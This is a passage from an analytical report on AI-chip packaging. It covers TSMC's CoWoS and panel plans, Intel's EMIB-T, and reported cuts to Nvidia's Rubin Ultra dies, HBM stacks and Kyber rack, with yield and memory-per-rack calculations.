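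The share of failed packages would roughly double, and each failure could scrap about twice as many chips. For every 1,000 packages, TSMC would lose about 1,270 chips instead of 280. This calculation leaves out the extra bending of a larger package, which would lower the yield, and any improvement in TSMC's methods, which would raise it.

### Panels and glass

TSMC plans to get around the limits of the round wafer with CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), which builds packages on rectangular panels. How much area this saves depends on the panel's size. A panel 300 mm square would hold nine square 9.5-reticle interposers, compared with five on a wafer. At 14 reticles, it would hold only four, compared with three on a wafer, and would use just 53% of its area, hardly better than a wafer. A panel 600 mm square would hold 25 of the 14-reticle interposers and use 83% of its area, but it would be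 much harder to keep flat. TrendForce's *Why Warpage Is the Key Challenge for AI Chip Packaging* (2026) calls warpage the central technical challenge of panel packaging.

Reports differ by about a year on when mass production will start. TSMC began delivering tools for a pilot line in February 2026, according to TrendForce, which expected trial production in 2027. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects mass production in the second half of 2028 and says it is meant to make packages above 9.5 reticles economical, according to TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026). All About Industries' *Panel-Level Packaging at TSMC* gives 2029. Even if Kuo is right, TSMC will probably have to make its first 14-reticle packages on wafers to have them in production in 2028.

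TSMC has played down the idea that panels will soon replace wafers. TSMC's Kevin Zhang argued in June 2026 that panels would not at first match the wiring density of wafers, so wafers would serve the largest AI processors for longer, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC has a financial reason to defend wafers because it is spending heavily on wafer equipment. But the argument is plausible, because fine wiring is harder to align across a large panel that bends. Zhang's argument also fits Kuo's account if CoPoS starts with very large packages that can use coarser wiring.

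Many accounts link CoPoS to glass, which can play several roles. ProPakistani's *TSMC's New Tech Could Improve Performance and Cut AI Chip Costs* (2026) reports that Kuo expects the first version to use glass only temporarily. TrendForce says the longer-term goal is to replace silicon interposers with glass. Mujtaba claims in *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Packaging to Replace CoWoS* that glass-core substrates will cut costs by 30%.

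Glass insulates well, which reduces interference between wires, and manufacturers can adjust how much it expands. But it has serious drawbacks compared with silicon. Sharma, Doppa and colleagues (2025), in *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, give its stiffness as 50 to 75 gigapascals, against 130 to 180 for silicon, and write that glass interposers warp about ten times as much. Glass also conducts heat about 130 times less well. They propose embedding some of the chips inside the glass to make it stiffer, but the embedded chips would add heat that the glass conducts away poorly. Glass is more promising as a replacement for the organic core of a substrate, since it is stiffer than resin and can expand at nearly the same rate as silicon.

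### Intel's EMIB-T

Intel's EMIB-T technology avoids the large interposer by placing small silicon bridges in the package substrate, so the size of a round wafer no longer limits the size of the package. Vertical connections through the bridges carry power up to the dies, which Intel says reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80% compared with its older bridges.

The substrate then becomes the problem. Ahmad and colleagues saw an Intel sample 240 mm square, equal in area to about 67 reticles, and found it severely warped. The 67-reticle figure covers the whole package, whereas TSMC counts only the interposer. If the whole package were counted, TSMC's 5.5-reticle package, with its 100 mm substrate, would come to almost 12 reticles, so Intel's size targets may not be directly comparable with TSMC's.

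Kuo explains in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that the reported yield of about 90% comes from validating a technology still in development, not from production. He considers it a very good result for that stage, but expects raising it from 90% to 98% to be harder than reaching 90%. TSMC's 98% comes from volume production, so the gap between the two figures can't show how Intel will perform once it makes EMIB-T in volume.

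Customers are interested anyway, partly because CoWoS has been oversubscribed for more than two years. Google reportedly plans to use EMIB-T for Humufish, an AI processor due in the second half of 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* adds that the memory maker SK hynix is testing its HBM with Intel's packaging. According to Kuo, the number of Humufish processors will depend on both substrate supply and EMIB-T's yield. TSMC, which is due to make the processor's main die, is still deciding how much scarce wafer capacity to set aside for it, partly because it does not yet know how many packages Intel can complete.

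## Rubin, Rubin Ultra and their racks: the plan meets the products

Nvidia's Rubin processor and its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, show how TSMC's size targets compare with actual products. Rubin, whose package reportedly measures 5.5 reticles, reached customers in 2026. Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for 2027 with twice as many compute dies and memory stacks, which would not fit in a package of Rubin's size. Analysts and news outlets have since reported that Nvidia halved the design, that Rubin Ultra may have less memory than Rubin, and that the rack meant for it has been delayed to 2028.

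### Rubin, now shipping

A Rubin package contains two compute dies close to the reticle limit, two input/output dies and eight stacks of HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. This matches the 12 chips per package that Nvidia lists in its specifications. The stacks hold 288 GB in total, or 36 GB each, which is the capacity of 12 memory dies of 3 GB. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes that the previous generation already had as much memory.

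Nvidia does not list the package's dimensions in these specifications, so the 5.5-reticle figure relies on the Taiwanese newspaper report that TrendForce cited. TSMC's packages of that size can hold up to 12 memory stacks, but Rubin uses eight, the same number as a 3.3-reticle package. Rubin is therefore evidence that TSMC can deliver the larger interposer in volume, but not that it can deliver one with 12 stacks.

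Nvidia has changed Rubin's stated memory bandwidth twice. The early figure was about 13 TB/s, with each data connection running at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Nvidia raised the figure to 22 TB/s in January 2026 and lowered it to 19.2 TB/s in the autumn, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) describes the last change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. At 19.2 TB/s, each connection runs at about 9.4 Gb/s, below the 10 Gb/s that TSMC expects advanced base dies to exceed. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that poor base dies from Micron and SK hynix had made it hard to run Rubin with faster memory.

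The main product built from these packages is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin packages and 36 of Nvidia's Vera central processors. It has 20.7 TB of HBM4 with a combined bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between processors, makes the 72 packages work as one machine. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026, that the rack had shipped, and names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies running it.

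### Rubin Ultra as Nvidia announced it

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in 2025 with four compute dies, each about the size of a reticle, and 16 memory stacks holding about 1 TB. At its GTC conference in March 2026, it showed a tray for the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* describes the package as the first AI processor with a terabyte of memory (HBM4E) and gives 2027 as its release date.

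A rough estimate of the silicon area shows that this design could not fit on a 5.5-reticle interposer, which has 4,719 mm². Four compute dies of 800 mm² each cover 3,200 mm². Backlist's *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030* puts a 4 GB HBM4E die at 145 to 150 mm², so 16 stacks would add about 2,300 to 2,400 mm². The total is at least 5,500 mm², even without input/output dies or gaps. Backlist is an anonymous news aggregator and a weak source, but the conclusion hardly depends on its figure, because the design could fit only if each stack were smaller than 95 mm².

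Rubin Ultra therefore needed something close to the 9.5-reticle package that TSMC plans for 2027. The dies and stacks would have covered about two-thirds of that interposer. Placing the 16 stacks Nvidia wanted may have been harder than finding enough area, since TSMC's slides listed 12 for that size, though TSMC's 2025 target had allowed for more than 12.

By the same estimate, Rubin's two compute dies and eight stacks cover about 2,800 mm². That would nearly fill a 3.3-reticle interposer even without the input/output dies, but it fits comfortably on a 5.5-reticle one.

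### Why NVL144 and NVL576 changed meaning

The number in a name such as NVL72 is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVLink joins. In 2025, Nvidia decided to count each compute die as a GPU, and in 2026 it went back to counting packages, so the same name can refer to two very different machines.

| Name | Meaning in Nvidia's 2025 plans | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 packages of the generation before Rubin | 72 Rubin or Rubin Ultra packages in one rack |
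| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages with two compute dies each | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one rack |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages with four compute dies each, in one rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages in eight racks |

The machine Nvidia called NVL144 in 2025 now ships as NVL72. The 2025 version of NVL576 had 2,304 memory stacks, according to Wccftech, or 16 for each of its 144 packages.

Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, holds 72 packages, and its new one, Kyber, is meant to hold 144. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis article on the March conference, that Nvidia uses optical links only where the distance is too great for copper wiring. Copper is enough inside both racks. The new NVL576 would join eight Oberon racks with optical links, and Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing.

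### The reported switch from four dies to two

Signs of trouble first appeared in the spring. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* cites reports from Taiwan's Commercial Times that the four-die CoWoS-L package was warping in several directions, causing the compute dies to lose proper contact with the substrate. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly scaled back to dual die design* adds that industry analysts saw the change to a dual-die design as a move from joining dies inside one package to joining them on the circuit board. The four dies would presumably sit in two packages, side by side.

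At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra because of "manufacturing execution concerns". The replacement has two compute dies and eight HBM4E stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, which warns that the information is unofficial. The concerns could include warpage or cooling. Tom's Hardware says cooling four large dies and 16 stacks is hard and costly.

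The Commercial Times and SemiAnalysis report the same outcome, though they may have relied on some of the same suppliers for information. Warpage is a plausible cause because the package was larger than the size at which TSMC's engineers had expected assembly to become the bottleneck, but neither Nvidia nor TSMC has published measurements of the warpage.

If the reports are right, Rubin Ultra now has the same number of dies and stacks as Rubin and should fit on a 5.5-reticle interposer. TSMC would lose the best-known product for its 9.5-reticle package a year before that package is due. TSMC could still meet its target, because another customer could use the larger size in 2027. The change could help explain why TSMC said so little about 9.5 reticles in 2026, although this pattern began in April, before SemiAnalysis's report.

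### The Kyber delay

Separately, SemiAnalysis reported on July 5 that the Kyber rack had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, a large circuit board that stands between the processor trays and the NVLink switch trays and carries every connection between them.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the board as nearly a square meter in area, with 78 layers made by pressing together three 26-layer sections. Its copper lines are no more than 25 µm apart, and their impedance may vary by no more than 5%. Signals degrade more easily as the number of layers grows. The alternative to the board would be more than 20,000 separate cables.

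None of this involves CoWoS. The midplane would be just as hard to make if every package in the rack had two compute dies, and even a flawless four-die package would have had to wait for it. The delay is therefore not evidence about whether TSMC can build larger packages.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap called NVL72x2, two Oberon racks placed back to back, because its largest customers did not want to run two cabinets as one machine. Without it, copper could link at most 72 Rubin Ultra packages together in 2027. Each package has two compute dies, so that would be 144 linked dies, compared with 576 in Nvidia's 2025 plan.

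Nvidia told Tom's Hardware on July 6 only that "our roadmap is intact," which could mean the original roadmap or one it had already revised. Nine days later, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reported Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track," which is equally ambiguous. None of these statements confirms or clearly denies the redesign.

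Nvidia added a chip to the Rubin family in November. Rubin HPC, a processor for scientific computing due in 2028, will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in Rubin, according to Deutscher (2026) in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*. The extra cores could come from more dies or from giving these cores a larger share of each die, so the core count alone does not show whether the chip needs a larger package.

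### Less memory in each stack

A third set of reports, in August, concerned the memory. TrendForce (2026) wrote that Nvidia had begun to evaluate cheaper alternatives to its planned stacks of 12 HBM4E dies. It attributed this to a general memory shortage expected in 2027, which would limit the wafers available for HBM, and to uncertainty about when 12-high HBM4E would pass its tests and what its yield would be. According to Circuits Assembly's *DRAM shortage could push Nvidia to reduce Rubin Ultra HBM configuration*, the alternatives were 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4, and Nvidia had not settled the final specification.

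With eight stacks, 4 GB per HBM4E die and 3 GB per HBM4 die, the options work out as follows.

| Stack | Calculation | Memory per package | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4E | 8 × 12 × 4 GB | 384 GB | 33% more |
| 12-high HBM4 | 8 × 12 × 3 GB | 288 GB | the same |
| 8-high HBM4E | 8 × 8 × 4 GB | 256 GB | 11% less |
| 8-high HBM4 | 8 × 8 × 3 GB | 192 GB | 33% less |

The two lowest results match a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, Nvidia was testing versions with 192 and 256 GB, some with HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some with fewer than the 16 stacks it had announced. The match also supports the reported change to eight stacks, since 16 of even the smallest stacks would hold 384 GB.

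In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving to 8-high stacks. If so, Rubin Ultra would have less memory than Rubin. Wang attributes the change to cost and a greater emphasis on bandwidth. A shorter stack has fewer memory dies but the same number of data connections, so it can be as fast as a taller one. At Rubin's bandwidth, a processor could read all of a 192 GB memory in 10 milliseconds, compared with 15 for 288 GB. That suits text generation by a language model, which depends heavily on how fast the processor can read its memory. But a large model would need more processors to hold it. In *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, Li (2026) expects cloud providers to weigh the cost of the extra processors.

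The fall from about 1 TB to 192 GB thus has several causes:

- 1,024 GB = 16 stacks × 16 dies × 4 GB
- 192 GB = 8 stacks × 8 dies × 3 GB

Halving the number of stacks halves the package's memory. It does not reduce the memory per compute die, because the number of compute dies also halves. The reported reason for using fewer stacks is that the package is difficult to manufacture. Shorter stacks cut the memory per compute die from 256 to 128 GB, and less dense memory dies cut it further to 96 GB. Both of these changes are reportedly due to the cost and supply of HBM.

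The stack height Nvidia originally planned is uncertain. Wccftech reports that the original 1 TB relied on 16-high stacks, but TrendForce says that Nvidia's baseline was 12-high from 2025 until mid-2026. Sixteen 12-high stacks would hold only 768 GB, so the advertised 1 TB may have been the most Nvidia hoped to offer.

Memory cuts in other Nvidia products make the shortage more plausible. TrendForce says that Nvidia also decided to halve the memory modules for the Vera processors, which sit outside the CoWoS package and use an ordinary type of memory. PCWPlus reports that Nvidia has lowered the official HBM capacity of the smaller, eight-processor HGX Rubin NVL8 system from 2.3 to 2 TB.

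### Memory per rack

The changes add up when a buyer counts memory by the rack.

| Rack | Packages | Memory per package | Memory per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 with Rubin (shipping) | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Kyber with Rubin Ultra as announced | 144 | 1,024 GB | 147 TB |
| Kyber with reduced Rubin Ultra | 144 | 192–256 GB | 28–37 TB |
| NVL72 with reduced Rubin Ultra | 72 | 192–256 GB | 14–18 TB |

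Nvidia originally planned a 2027 rack with seven times as much memory as the one it now ships. If all the reports are correct, the 2027 rack will instead have 11 to 33% less memory than the current one. At 192 GB per package, it would have less than a tenth of the memory originally planned. It would have half as many packages as planned because of the midplane, and the rest of the shortfall comes from the smaller package and the cuts to each stack. If Nvidia kept 12-high HBM4E, the NVL72 rack would have 28 TB, a third more than today.

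### One large package or two smaller ones

A buyer can replace one four-die package with two two-die packages and have the same number of compute dies, but data passing between the two pairs must then leave the package. A Rubin package exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 TB/s, but with other packages, over NVLink, at only 3 TB/s. The longer path also uses more energy per bit, the problem that led Chiang to replace circuit-board wiring with silicon. How much the split slows a program depends on how often the dies have to exchange results.

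Kyber was meant to reduce the drawback by linking twice as many packages in one rack. But that moves the fine wiring from the interposer to the midplane, which turned out to be hard to manufacture too. Tom's Hardware notes that the smaller package should cost less, but that customers may spend more in total if they need more racks to get the same number of compute dies. It also expects a halved Rubin Ultra to compete less well with AMD's Instinct MI500 series.

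Smaller packages waste fewer chips each time one fails. If each chip attaches successfully 99.86% of the time, as TSMC's 98% yield suggests, about 28 out of 1,000 packages with four compute dies and 16 memory stacks would fail, wasting about 570 chips. If Nvidia put the same chips into 2,000 packages of half the size, about 29 would fail, wasting about 290 chips. The saving is about 1.4% of all the chips, which seems too small to justify abandoning a flagship design. Bending and heat, which this calculation leaves out, are more likely reasons for the reported change.
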